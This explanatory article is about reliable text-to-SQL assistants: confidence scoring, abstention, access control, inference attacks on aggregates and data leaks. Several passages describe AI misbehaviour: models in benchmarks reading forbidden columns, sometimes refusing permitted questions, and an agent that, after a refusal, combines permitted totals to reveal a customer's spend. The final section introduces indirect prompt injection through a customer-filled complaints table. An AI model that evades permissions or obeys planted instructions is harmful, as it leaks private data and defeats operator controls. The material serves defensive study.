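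A confidence score is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are right, about 60% of those that score 0.6 are right, and so on. Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping answers with similar scores, finding the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging those gaps. In Richardson's test, the average gap for GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence was 50 percentage points.

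A confidence score can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If every answer scores 0.95 and 95% of them are right, calibration is perfect, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the score is no help in finding the errors. If every right answer scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the AUROC is 1, but anyone who reads 0.98 as a probability will be badly misled. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because a company can check a sample of answers and replace each score with the accuracy it observed for answers with that score. This doesn't improve the ranking if the answers stay in the same order.

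### The threshold for showing an answer

How sure the assistant should be before it shows an answer depends on how much harm a wrong one does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *N* points. If the probability that an answer is right is *p*, showing it earns on average

*p* − *N*(1 − *p*)

points. This is more than 0, the value of abstaining, only when

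*p* > *N* / (1 + *N*)

| Cost of a wrong answer (*N*) | Show the answer only if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 91% |

Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 work. They also cover the case where refusing an unanswerable question earns a point. If a question has probability *ε* of being unanswerable, abstaining earns *ε* points on average, so the threshold rises to (*N* + *ε*) / (1 + *N*). With *N* = 10 and *ε* = 5%, the increase is only from 90.9% to 91.4%.

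The rule works only if *p* is well calibrated, and someone has to choose *N*. A manager curious about last week's sales might accept an *N* of 1, but a figure for the annual accounts needs a much higher *N*.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing such a target into benchmark instructions, so that models have a reason to abstain. Present models don't follow these targets reliably. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for wrong answers and found that models kept answering even when the likely penalty far outweighed the reward. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model called Gemma 27B, given no instructions about a threshold, abstained more than half the time only when its confidence was below about 39%. By the formula above, that threshold would suit a user who loses only 0.6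 points for a wrong answer. Neither experiment used databases, but both suggest that ordinary code, rather than the model, should compare the score with the threshold and decide whether to answer.

### Tests on health records

Researchers have studied abstention most closely with hospital databases, where a wrong laboratory value could harm a patient. *EHRSQL* (2023) collected questions from more than 200 staff at a Korean university hospital and kept even those that the databases could not answer. *TrustSQL* (2024) introduced a score that uses the points above and also gives 1 point for refusing an unanswerable question.

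A 2024 competition, which Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, used this score with a penalty of 10. A fifth of its 1,167 test questions were unanswerable, so a system that refused everything would score 20 out of 100. The difference between a team's scores with and without the penalty reveals how many wrong answers it gave:

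| Team | Score without penalty | Score with penalty of 10 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research and KAIST | 88.2 | 81.3 | 8 |
| ProbGate | 81.9 | 74.2 | 9 |
| AIRI NLP | 68.9 | 44.0 | 29 |
| Project PRIMUS | 14.1 | −713.4 | 849 |
| Refusing everything | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Judging by its scores, the winning team also refused about 130 questions it could have answered. ProbGate withheld queries that the model had assigned a low probability (*ProbGate at EHRSQL 2024*, 2024). The second-place team showed a query only if three models agreed.

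A company's own assistant would probably make more errors than the teams' systems did. The teams had more than 5,000 training examples for the same database, and most types of test question also appeared in training. The organisers add that one effective technique, training on the test questions with guessed labels, might not work in live use.

Later tests produced weaker results. In *M3* (2025), a small open model refused to answer 69 of 100 unanswerable questions. Its main error was running a valid query on a related column and presenting the result as the answer to the user's question.

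*SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) tested software that inspects a query before it runs and either keeps it, corrects it or rejects the question. A method that first decided whether the question was answerable caught 93% of unanswerable questions but preserved only 80% of correct queries. A method that did everything in one step preserved 98% of correct queries but caught only 71% of unanswerable questions. None of the seven methods recognised more than 39% of ambiguous questions, such as "Sodium?".

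Abstaining is harder when the schema contains the right columns but the records don't support an answer. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes pairs of questions that differ in one condition, so that the records answer one but not the other. One question asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium exceeded a limit. The patient had received insulin only before then, but one model reported the earlier dose.

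Seven large models averaged 62% on the supported questions and 38% on the unsupported ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83% and 58%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63% and 26%. An abstention counted only if the agent had found evidence for it. Telling models to check their evidence changed their scores on unsupported questions by −0.5 to +6 points. Training worked far better. It raised a small model, Qwen3-14B, from 12% to 70% on supported questions and from 6% to 63% on unsupported ones.

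Song and colleagues applied Chow's rule to five agents that used older models. They trained small classifiers to estimate how likely an agent's answer was to be right, based on its queries, results and reasoning. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the GPT-4o agent answered 55% of questions instead of 84%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 54% to 69%. With a penalty of 9, an answer has to be at least 90% likely to be right, and the estimate for GPT-4o exceeded 90% on only three of the 2,101 test questions. The system scored the same as one that refuses every question, but still far better than GPT-4o without the classifiers.

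The classifiers worked best on the weakest agents, whose runs were full of error messages. Their AUROC was 0.92 for two weak models and 0.76 for GPT-4o, whose failed runs looked more like its successful ones. Song and colleagues warn that such scores may become less informative as agents improve.

### Where a score can come from

A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect. Another is the probability the model gave each token as it wrote the query. If a query has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, their average is 0.98 but their product is 0.45, so multiplying them penalises long queries. In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025) improved on both methods by ignoring tokens that don't affect the result, such as optional keywords, and combining the probabilities of equivalent spellings. Not every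 developer makes token probabilities available, and Richardson notes that Anthropic does not.

Agreement needs no access to the model's internals. The application asks the same question several times and compares the results. Suppose the shop's assistant answers the manager's question five times, and four queries return 300 euros while one returns 350. One way to score this is with entropy, which measures how spread out the results are:

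*H* = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50

If all five results were different, entropy would reach its maximum, ln 5 = 1.61. Dividing the actual entropy by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a score of 0.69. But the score is the same whether the manager sees 300 or 350, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. By contrast, the share of results that match the shown answer is 0.8 if the assistant shows 300 and 0.2 if it shows 350.

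A second model can act as a judge, reading the question, the schema and the query to estimate whether the query is right. A judge can notice a missing condition even when every repeated query omits it, but it can also raise false alarms. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) had four models judge the human-written reference queries for 106 BIRD questions about finance. People confirmed 27 errors among the queries the judges flagged. The best judge caught 85% of these errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of queries, while the next best caught 74% and raised more than twice as many false alarms.

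Two studies compared such signals for BIRD queries written by GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the AUROC of each:

| Signal | Entezari Maleki and colleagues | Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58–0.63 | 0.64 |
| Token probabilities | 0.72–0.83 | 0.67 |
| Agreement among query results | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| One judge | Not tested | 0.72–0.78 |
| Judges from two developers combined | Not tested | 0.82 |

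Stated confidence performed poorly in both studies. The other figures differ widely even though the model and benchmark were the same, probably because the studies used different questions and sampling settings. An AUROC from one study is therefore a poor guide to how well the same signal will perform elsewhere.

Ordinary checks on tables, joins and numbers are useful for rejecting an answer, but most don't rank answers well. In Richardson's test, checking whether a query ran and returned rows ranked answers no better than chance.

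Richardson also trained small judges on labelled examples. They scored 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training, but only about 0.66 on new ones. A company with many checked answers from its own database could use such a judge cheaply, but it should test any judge trained on other companies' data before buying it.

### Venkat and Anjali's audit

Venkat and Anjali tested a confidence score that a commercial product attaches to every answer, using a reference version of the scoring software instead of the product's own code. They founded the company that makes the product, though many of their results are unfavourable to it.

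The score runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted average of several checks. They test the tables and joins behind each query, compare the figures in the text with the query results, look for unsupported claims and missing parts of the answer, and measure how closely repeated answers agree. Serious faults cap the score at 0.59. The system shows answers that score at least 0.80, shows those from 0.60 up to 0.80 with a warning, and withholds the rest. The designers chose the weights and thresholds by judgement.

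GPT-5.1 answered each BIRD question five times. The confidence score applied to the first answer, and GPT-5.4 marked that answer against the reference. Of the 1,515 answers GPT-5.4 could mark, 72.9% were right. The score separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.624. The system withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers, but also 35.7% of the right ones.

Unrequested comments were the main cause of the score's poor performance. One part of the score took the lower of two values, one for agreement among the five results and one for unsupported claims. A single unsupported claim set the second value to zero, so this part of the score was zero even when all five results were identical. The agreement value alone had an AUROC of 0.696, but taking the lower of the two values reduced this to 0.620. Unsupported claims also capped the whole score for 30% of answers, and 71.9% of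 those answers were right, which is close to the overall accuracy.

The score looked much better in a test with planted errors. The researchers took right answers and introduced eight kinds of error, with 60 examples of each:

| Error | Share withheld |
|---|---|
| Non-existent table | 100% |
| Bad join | 100% |
| Placeholder code used as a value | 100% |
| Wrong number in the text | 100% |
| Wrong time period | 90% |
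| Wrong aggregation, such as an average instead of a sum | 75% |
| Reversed comparison or sorting | 75% |
| Missing rows or a missing column | 70% |
| Wrong answers that GPT-5.1 actually gave | 43.7% |

The planted errors were the kinds that the checks look for, whereas GPT-5.1's own errors seldom involved an invented table and more often came from misreading the question. The results on planted errors also overstate how well the score works, because the system had withheld 33% to 42% of these answers before anyone changed them. A vendor that reports results only for planted errors can therefore make its checks look far more effective than they are.

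Venkat and Anjali then wrote a simpler rule. The score is the share of the five results that match the shown answer, and the other checks can lower it but never raise it. If no check intervenes, four or five matching results are enough to show the answer, three produce a warning, and with fewer the system withholds it. They fixed the rule and four predictions before GPT-5.1 answered any Spider questions. It then answered 92.6% of the 983 questions they kept correctly:

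| Result on Spider | Original score | New rule | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.566 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| Right answers withheld | 49.0% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 54.8% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Accuracy of answers shown without a warning | 93.9% | 95.7% | 95.5% |

As predicted, the new rule ranked answers better than the original score, and the system withheld fewer right answers without making the answers it showed less accurate. Part of this gain came from withholding fewer answers overall, both right and wrong. If the original score had withheld the same share of wrong answers as the new rule, it would have withheld about 31% of the right ones, still far more than the new rule's 8.8%.

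The other two predictions failed. Venkat and Anjali expected answers with an empty final result to be at least 30 points less accurate than average, but the drop on Spider was smaller. They also expected the new rule to rank answers at least as well as agreement alone, but it ranked them slightly worse, by a difference within the margin of error. Compared with agreement alone, the extra checks removed 157 right answers and 9 wrong ones from the group shown without a warning. The system withheld 46 more right answers and no additional wrong ones.

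The Spider test is weaker evidence than its advance predictions make it seem. It included 73 wrong answers, fewer than the planned minimum of 100. The researchers had lost their original testing software and rebuilt it after making the predictions. They also concede that the BIRD results had already made the main prediction likely to come true. The extra checks might help more with a company's untidy records than with these clean databases.

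### Judges and agreement compared

Richardson's judges clearly outranked agreement, but Venkat and Anjali's results were mixed. They asked GPT-5.1 for the probability that each of its own answers was right:

| Test | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of judge | AUROC of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, first run | 0.721 | 0.715 | 0.771 |
| BIRD, second run | 0.739 | 0.689 | 0.769 |
| Spider | 0.749 | 0.805 | 0.837 |

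The strength of the judge may explain much of the difference between the studies. Richardson's best judges were stronger than the model that wrote the queries, while GPT-5.1 was judging its own output. When Richardson used GPT-4o-mini to judge queries from the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, the judge's advantage over agreement shrank.

The form of the judge's assessment also matters. The product already used a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, to list faults in each answer, but a score based on that list reached only 0.58 to 0.63.

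Combining signals from different developers' models looks more promising than choosing between agreement and a judge. The scores from Richardson's GPT-4o and Claude judges had a correlation of only 0.43, which suggests that they often made different mistakes. Their combined score was well calibrated, with an average gap of 3 percentage points. Venkat and Anjali had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each Spider question once and used its result to break ties between GPT-5.1 answers with the same agreement score. This raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800.

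### What counts as a right answer

A confidence score can look better or worse depending on how testers mark the answers. On the first BIRD run, 72.9% of GPT-5.1's answers were counted as right under Venkat and Anjali's original marker, 82.6% under a rebuilt version of it, and 54.2% under BIRD's own method, which requires identical results. The new rule beat the original score under all three marking methods.

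Smaller differences depended more on how answers were marked. When the identical-results rule was used for marking, the new rule ranked Spider answers better than agreement alone, and GPT-5.1 as a judge did worse than agreement in every test. The gain from adding Claude's answers held under both kinds of marking. Two people checked the model's marking of ten Spider answers and agreed with it each time, but ten answers are too few to establish how accurate the marking is.

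The marking matters even more when developers promise a maximum error rate. Conformal methods use a set of marked questions to set a threshold that should keep wrong answers to similar new questions within a chosen limit on average. The limit usually applies to all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If an assistant with a 10% limit answers only half of its questions, up to a fifth of the answers it shows may be wrong.

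In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested such a promise on 508 Spider-based questions. They set the limit at 10% and marked the queries by execution accuracy on a single database, as is standard. Two SQL experts judged the answers from two of the models and found true error rates of 20.0% and 17.2%. Lucky matches, like the one in the shop's southern sales, and faulty reference queries distort this marking. The mathematics of the promise was sound, but it guaranteed agreement with the marking rather than correct answers.

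### When every attempt is wrong

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If all five of the shop assistant's queries wrongly include refunds, each returns 350 euros and the agreement score is a perfect 1. Wrong answers often repeat across runs. At least four of the five results matched for 40 of GPT-5.1's 73 wrong answers on Spider, and for 107 of the 249 wrong answers on the second BIRD run.

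Richardson found that agreement was least informative on simple queries, where the model's answers often agreed with each other but were wrong. On these queries, agreement had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for a judge. This is a problem for companies because managers are least likely to check the answers to simple questions.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that repeated identical errors were as common or more common as models grew larger. Four common error-detection methods had trouble catching these errors, but using a second model helped.

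A second model doesn't help if both models lack the same information. If nobody has recorded whether the shop counts refunds as sales, models from two developers may well make the same assumption, and a judge has no basis for correcting it. Venkat and Anjali's system likewise misinterpreted "water used" in the same way on repeated runs, and only an expert's definition fixed the error.

### The cost of withholding right answers

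Withholding an answer has a cost too, because a manager who gets no figure has to ask an analyst or guess. The points system gives a simple way to compare this cost with the errors avoided. On Spider, the new rule withheld 80 right answers and 26 wrong ones. Compared with showing everything, this gives up 80 points and saves 26 × *N*, so it pays only if a wrong answer costs more than about 3.1 points. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

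| Test and score | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Withholding pays if *N* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, original score | 446 | 40 | 11.2 |
| Spider, new rule | 80 | 26 | 3.1 |
| Spider, agreement alone | 34 | 26 | 1.3 |
| BIRD second run, original score | 558 | 134 | 4.2 |
| BIRD second run, new rule | 134 | 114 | 1.2 |
| BIRD second run, agreement alone | 110 | 107 | 1.0 |

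For a user with an *N* of 10, the original score on Spider was worse than no score. It saved 400 points by withholding wrong answers but lost 446 by withholding right ones. Withholding is harder to justify on Spider than on BIRD because GPT-5.1 made fewer mistakes on Spider, so the same rate of false alarms means withholding more right answers for each error caught.

If an assistant is often wrong, withholding doubtful answers leaves few answers, and many of those are still wrong. GPT-4o-mini answered only 45% of Richardson's BIRD questions correctly. When the target was at most 30% errors, the assistant using the combined score answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. No threshold on agreement alone met the target. A company in this position should improve its definitions or its model before tuning a threshold.

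Calculating agreement is also expensive. With five attempts, GPT-5.1 needed 23 model calls and about 171,000 input tokens per BIRD question, roughly five times as much as for a single answer. Because the attempts ran at the same time, a typical question took about 18 seconds on a discounted, slower service. A company could save money by repeating only the questions whose answers matter most.

Showing an answer with a warning is a compromise between showing it alone and withholding it, but Venkat and Anjali did not test whether readers act on warnings. They recommend giving the cause with every warning or refusal. For the shop, "two of the five attempts included refunds" is more useful than a score of 0.6, because the manager then knows what to ask the finance team.

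## What the assistant is allowed to read and reveal

A correct answer can still do harm if it reaches the wrong person. Suppose the sales manager runs the North, and the shop's policy lets regional managers see only their own region's customers. If the manager asks what Cy, a customer in another region, has spent, the assistant can run a correct query and reply "400 euros" with a full citation. An ordinary question is enough to cause such a leak, though attackers can also cause one by planting instructions in the data.

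### Whose permissions count

The manager signs in to the assistant under their own name, but the assistant reaches the database through a separate account that a developer set up. The database usually checks only that account. If the account can read every table, everyone who uses the assistant effectively can too. Security engineers call such a program a "confused deputy" because it uses its own broad rights on behalf of someone who has fewer.

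Giving the assistant one powerful database account is convenient because the account works for every question and nobody has to match users to accounts. *Protocols, Permissions & the Lethal Trifecta*, from the course notes Data Systems in the Agentic Era, warns that MCP servers running on a user's own machine commonly inherit whatever credentials are there, with no separate identity for each call. MCP specifies how users sign in to remote servers, but each server's developer decides what a signed-in user may read.

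Database rules don't help if the account is exempt from them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), a statement from a database company, says that its row-level rules stay in force when an MCP server connects, but acknowledges that the server may run with higher privileges. The company advises developers never to connect agents directly to live data. That suits its own MCP server, which it built for prototyping and testing, but an assistant that reports this week's sales needs to read live data.

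Some developers filter the text of each query instead of restricting the account, for example by accepting only queries that start with `SELECT`. This is unreliable because a `SELECT` can call a function that changes data. An early example server from Anthropic had a stronger safeguard, running each query inside a read-only transaction. But it accepted several statements at once, so text beginning with `COMMIT;` ended the transaction, and the next statement ran with all the account's rights. Anthropic has since retired the server.

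### Telling the model to keep data private

The shop could also add a sentence to the model's instructions: "Regional managers may not see customers in other regions." Several benchmarks have measured how well models follow such rules.

One comes from Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*. They started with 3,160 questions about 53 databases, taken from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, which has larger schemas. A language model invented plausible job roles for each database and listed the columns each role could use, and four specialists reviewed the results. Pairing roles with questions gave 21,502 cases. The tested models received the schema, the role's permissions and the question, and had to write a query or refuse. The table shows how often they broke the rules, as a share of all questions:

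| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

About two-thirds of the BIRD cases called for a refusal, so GPT-5 answered at most about 16% of the questions it should have refused. Snowflake's small SQL model refused almost nothing, even though it wrote correct queries on BIRD about as often as GPT-5 did when there were no restrictions.

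These rates overstate how much data would leak. Fei and Yang also count a violation when a model answers a forbidden question with a query that reads only permitted columns. GPT-5-mini averaged 194 violations on BIRD's 1,534 questions, and 126 of them were of this kind. Such a query reveals nothing secret, but it probably answers a different question than the user asked, which makes it another silent error. The model used a real forbidden column on about 69 questions, or 4.5%.

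Hiding the forbidden columns from the model seems an obvious remedy, but it had mixed results:

| Result on BIRD's 1,534 questions | DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Used a forbidden column, full schema shown | 495 | 69 |
| Used a forbidden column, only permitted columns shown | 245 | 144 |
| Should have refused but used permitted columns, full schema shown | 269 | 126 |
| Should have refused but used permitted columns, only permitted columns shown | 360 | 266 |

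GPT-5-mini guessed the names of hidden columns, which is presumably easy when a table of employees is likely to have a `salary` column. It also substituted permitted columns more often, perhaps because the right column was no longer visible to it.

A second model can check the query before it runs. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) gave each database four roles with progressively less access. On the BIRD benchmark, GPT-4o-mini refused 76% of forbidden requests on its own and 95% when a separate call checked the SQL against the permissions. However, about 22% of the refusals with the separate check were wrong. Long permission lists also made the checks less reliable, which is a drawback for a company with hundreds of tables.

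Permissions can depend on how a query uses a column. A company might let analysts see average salaries but not individual ones. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) tested rules of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 had the rules in its instructions but still broke them in 20% of queries on a version of Spider and 18% on a version of BIRD.

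Their alternative uses software that tracks which clause of the query the model is writing and blocks the column names that the rules forbid there. With three open models, this cut violations to zero. When the obvious query was forbidden, the models often wrote a permitted one instead, such as an average in place of a list of salaries, though the user then needs to know about the switch. The method covers only basic SQL and needs access to the model's token probabilities, so Miyamoto and colleagues could not apply it to the Claude models. It also doesn't ensure that the queries are correct, and the largest open model got 18% right on BIRD questions that the rules allowed.

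These tests don't include the leading models of late 2026, which may well follow permissions more closely. But even a model that fails 1% of the time would protect salary data poorly, because an employee can rephrase a question a hundred times. Fei and Yang don't propose replacing the database's own controls with models. If the database enforces the permissions, a forbidden query fails or returns nothing secret, and the model's skill at refusing affects only how useful the assistant is.

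### Rules that the database enforces

Row-level security is a database rule that limits which rows each user can read. For the shop, in the database engine PostgreSQL, it might look like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_region ON customers
  FOR SELECT
  USING (region = current_setting('app.region'));
```

When the manager signs in, the application sets `app.region` to "North". PostgreSQL then applies the condition to every query on `customers`, however the model words the SQL. A query that looks for Cy in that table finds no such customer.

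This version has several gaps. The rule covers only `customers`, so a query on `orders` alone still returns order 104, including the customer number and the amount of 400 euros. The model can also change the setting with `SELECT set_config('app.region', 'South', false)`, which looks like an ordinary read. A rule based on the database login would be safer. PostgreSQL also exempts administrators and, by default, the table's owner, so the rule has no effect if the assistant connects as either.

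A restricted view is a stored query that the assistant can read like a table. The shop could create `northern_sales`, containing northern orders without customers' names, and withdraw the assistant's access to the original tables. A view is simple to check, but it covers only the questions that someone foresaw. By default, a PostgreSQL view reads its tables with the rights of the person who created it. If an administrator later creates a view of all sales and lets the assistant read it, the assistant can see southern orders again, even without access to the original tables.

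Column masking returns the row but replaces a sensitive value, such as a name, with `***`. In Microsoft's SQL Server, a query can still filter on the real value, so `WHERE name = 'Cy'` finds Cy's row. In products that apply the mask everywhere, every name becomes `***`, so a count of different names returns 1 and the model may report that the shop has one customer.

The most thorough arrangement is to pass the manager's identity to the database, which then applies the same permissions as if the manager had written the SQL. This arrangement fails if those permissions are too broad. Many employees can open tables they have never heard of, and an assistant that searches the whole schema will find those tables in seconds. The application also usually reuses open database connections, so if it doesn't reset the identity each time, one user's query can run with the previous user's permissions.

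An answer can be wrong even when permissions work correctly. If the manager asks for paid sales across the whole shop, the row rules make the database return 300 euros instead of 700, without an error. The model may then write "Total paid sales were 300 euros". *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes three ways to handle a question that the user's permissions only partly cover: refuse it, answer the permitted part and explain the limit, or ask the user to narrow it. For the shop, "300 euros in the North; you don't have access to other regions" would be accurate. The application has to add the part about access, because the database doesn't indicate which rows it left out.

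Relying on the model to anticipate row-level access rules can also lead it to refuse questions it should answer. In a small trial by Fei and Yang with 298 cases, GPT-5 broke such rules on only 2% of questions but wrongly refused 9%.

### Working out a hidden figure from permitted totals

Suppose the shop relaxes its policy. Managers may see totals for any region, but not what an individual customer spends, so the database refuses any total that covers fewer than two customers. The South has only Cy, and the database refuses its total. The manager can still ask for total paid sales, which cover three customers, and for the North, which covers two:

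700 − 300 = 400

The 400 euros are Cy's. The manager may not have to do the subtraction, because an agent that looks for another route after a refusal could run both permitted queries and report the difference as helpful extra work. The North's total isn't safe either, since Ben knows he spent 200 euros and could deduce that Ada spent 100.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, explain that a minimum group size needs a matching maximum, because a total for everyone except Cy exposes him just as a total for Cy alone does. If a database holds *n* people and the minimum is *k*, it should answer only for groups of *k* to *n* − *k* people. For the shop, *n* is 3 and *k* is 2, so the maximum would be 1, which is below the minimum, and the database could answer nothing.

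A larger database can answer some questions under both limits, but the limits still don't protect it. The paper gives the example of an invented college with 12 people, where the database answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10. Someone who knows that Dodd is the only female computer science professor can work out her salary from two permitted totals. The five women earn $90,000 in total, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000.

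Denning and colleagues call the second group a tracker. They also describe a general tracker, a single group *T* that works against anyone in the database. If *q* is the total salary of a group and *C* is the person of interest, then

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(*T*) − *q*(not *T*)

The first two groups both include *C*, while everyone else belongs to exactly one of them. Adding their totals and subtracting the total for everyone therefore leaves only the total for *C*. With the college's seven men as *T*, the figures in thousands are 119 + 90 − 104 − 90 = 15, which is Dodd's salary again. Any group of 2*k* to *n* − 2*k* people can serve as *T*, which here means four to eight people. Almost every database contains such a group, and finding one is usually easy. Limits strict enough to rule out trackers would leave few useful statistics.

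Rules about columns don't solve this either. Miyamoto and colleagues' "AggregateOnly" setting allows a column to be used only in counts, totals and averages, but it still permits the total or average salary of a group of one, which is that person's salary. They list inference across several queries as a separate problem.

Query auditing tries to solve this by keeping a record of earlier answers. *Secure Databases* (1979) criticised ordinary access controls for having "no notion of a history of information already given out". Because the manager already has the 700, an auditor would refuse to give the North's 300. The drawback is that an otherwise harmless question can be refused because of an earlier one. If the manager had asked in the opposite order, the auditor would have refused to give the shop's total instead. Two managers could also ask one question each and share the answers, so the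 auditor has to treat them as one person. It also has to account for changes in the data between questions. If the total rises from 700 to 790 overnight after one new order, the two totals reveal the value of that order.

Differential privacy adds random noise to the answers instead. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, were already discussing noise as a protection, and the modern version comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let *D* and *D′* be two databases that differ only in one person's records, and *M* the procedure that produces the noisy answer. For every set of possible answers *S*,

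Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any answer by no more than a factor of *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy and needs more noise.

Suppose the shop caps each customer's contribution to a total at 400 euros and sets *ε* to 1. A standard method then adds or subtracts an average of 400 euros of noise, which makes a total of 700 euros useless. If the shop had 10,000 customers and sales of 2 million euros, the same noise would change the total by only about 0.02%. Differential privacy therefore suits statistics about large groups much better than a manager's questions about a few accounts.

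A user could also repeat a question many times and average the answers to remove the noise, so the system has to limit how much it reveals in total and eventually stop answering or reuse old answers. The noise also makes the assistant's work harder to check, because a noisy total no longer matches the rows behind it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *SAFENLIDB* that the noise makes query results less accurate.

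Liu and colleagues instead trained models to recognise suspicious sequences of questions. Their test has 540 conversations, which include nine types of attack. GPT-4o correctly judged 92% of the "complement query" attacks, which seem closest to the shop's subtraction, but only 50% of the attacks that inferred secrets from aggregates. A much smaller model that they trained for the task reached 96% and 80%, so it would be a useful warning system but would still miss some attacks.

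### Copies outside the database

Database rules don't protect rows once they have left the database. When the model reads a query result, the application sends those rows to the company that runs the model, and usually sends them again with every later call in the conversation. How long the provider keeps them depends on its contract with the customer. The shop can reduce the exposure by having the database calculate totals and by letting the chart tool read stored results directly, so individual orders never reach the model.

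Other copies stay inside the company but reach people who couldn't have run the query:

| Copy | Possible exposure in the shop |
|---|---|
| Logs | An engineer fixing a fault reads Cy's order in a saved tool result |
| Conversation memory | The assistant saves "Cy is the only southern customer" and repeats it to another user |
| Shared chat | The owner sends the manager a link to a conversation that lists every customer |
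| Chart | An interactive chart shows regional totals, but its file contains the individual orders |
| Error message | "Permission denied for table planned_redundancies" reveals that the table exists |

An agent needs detailed error messages to repair its queries, but those details may expose information the user shouldn't see. The application can give the model the full message and show the user a general one, although the model may still repeat the details in its reply.

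Systems with several agents make further copies of data because the agents pass results to one another. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) cites the AgentLeak benchmark, in which messages between agents leaked sensitive data 69% of the time and final outputs 27%. A company that inspects only the final outputs would miss many of these leaks.

One remedy is to attach the restriction to the data, so that every copy keeps it. Microsoft 365 does this with confidentiality labels, and companies can set a policy that stops its assistant, Copilot Chat, from processing labelled emails. In January 2026 customers reported that Copilot was processing them anyway. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts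 folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft has deployed a fix. The case involved emails, not a database, and a tool ignoring a label is different from one employee reading another's mail, but it shows that an ordinary software fault can stop a label from being applied.

Cached answers are harder to label because they can depend on sensitive data that they don't contain. Many assistants save results to avoid running the same query twice. Sangaraju and Vissa give the example of a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to select 12,400 "high-value customers". The saved list contains no incomes, so the system gives it to a marketing agent whose department isn't allowed to see incomes. Marketing then learns something about the income of everyone on the list.

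In experiments, a shared memory that checked only the content of saved results had a leakage rate of 19% to 26%. The proposed solution stores each result with a list of the columns used to produce it, and reuses the result only for people allowed to read all of them. This removed the measured leaks and kept about 82% of the reuse. The design prevents these leaks as long as the list of columns is complete, but they returned when too much of the list was missing. The software that compiles the list can miss columns that a query reads through a view, so a company that uses restricted views would have to record those columns another way.

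## Instructions hidden in the data

Suppose the shop adds a table called `complaints`, which customers fill in through a form on its website. The manager asks the assistant to summarise this week's complaints. The assistant runs a correct query within the manager's permissions, but one of the rows contains instructions to the assistant instead of a complaint about an order, and the model may follow them.

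Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text it reads as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or operator. Researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the text comes from stored data rather than from the user. An attacker can do this by writing text in a field that the assistant will later read, without having access to the assistant itself.

### How it differs from SQL injection

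In ordinary SQL injection, a website's code pastes whatever a visitor types into a query, so a visitor who types SQL can change what the query does. Parameterised queries fix this completely by sending the query and the visitor's text to the database engine separately, so the engine treats the text only as a value.

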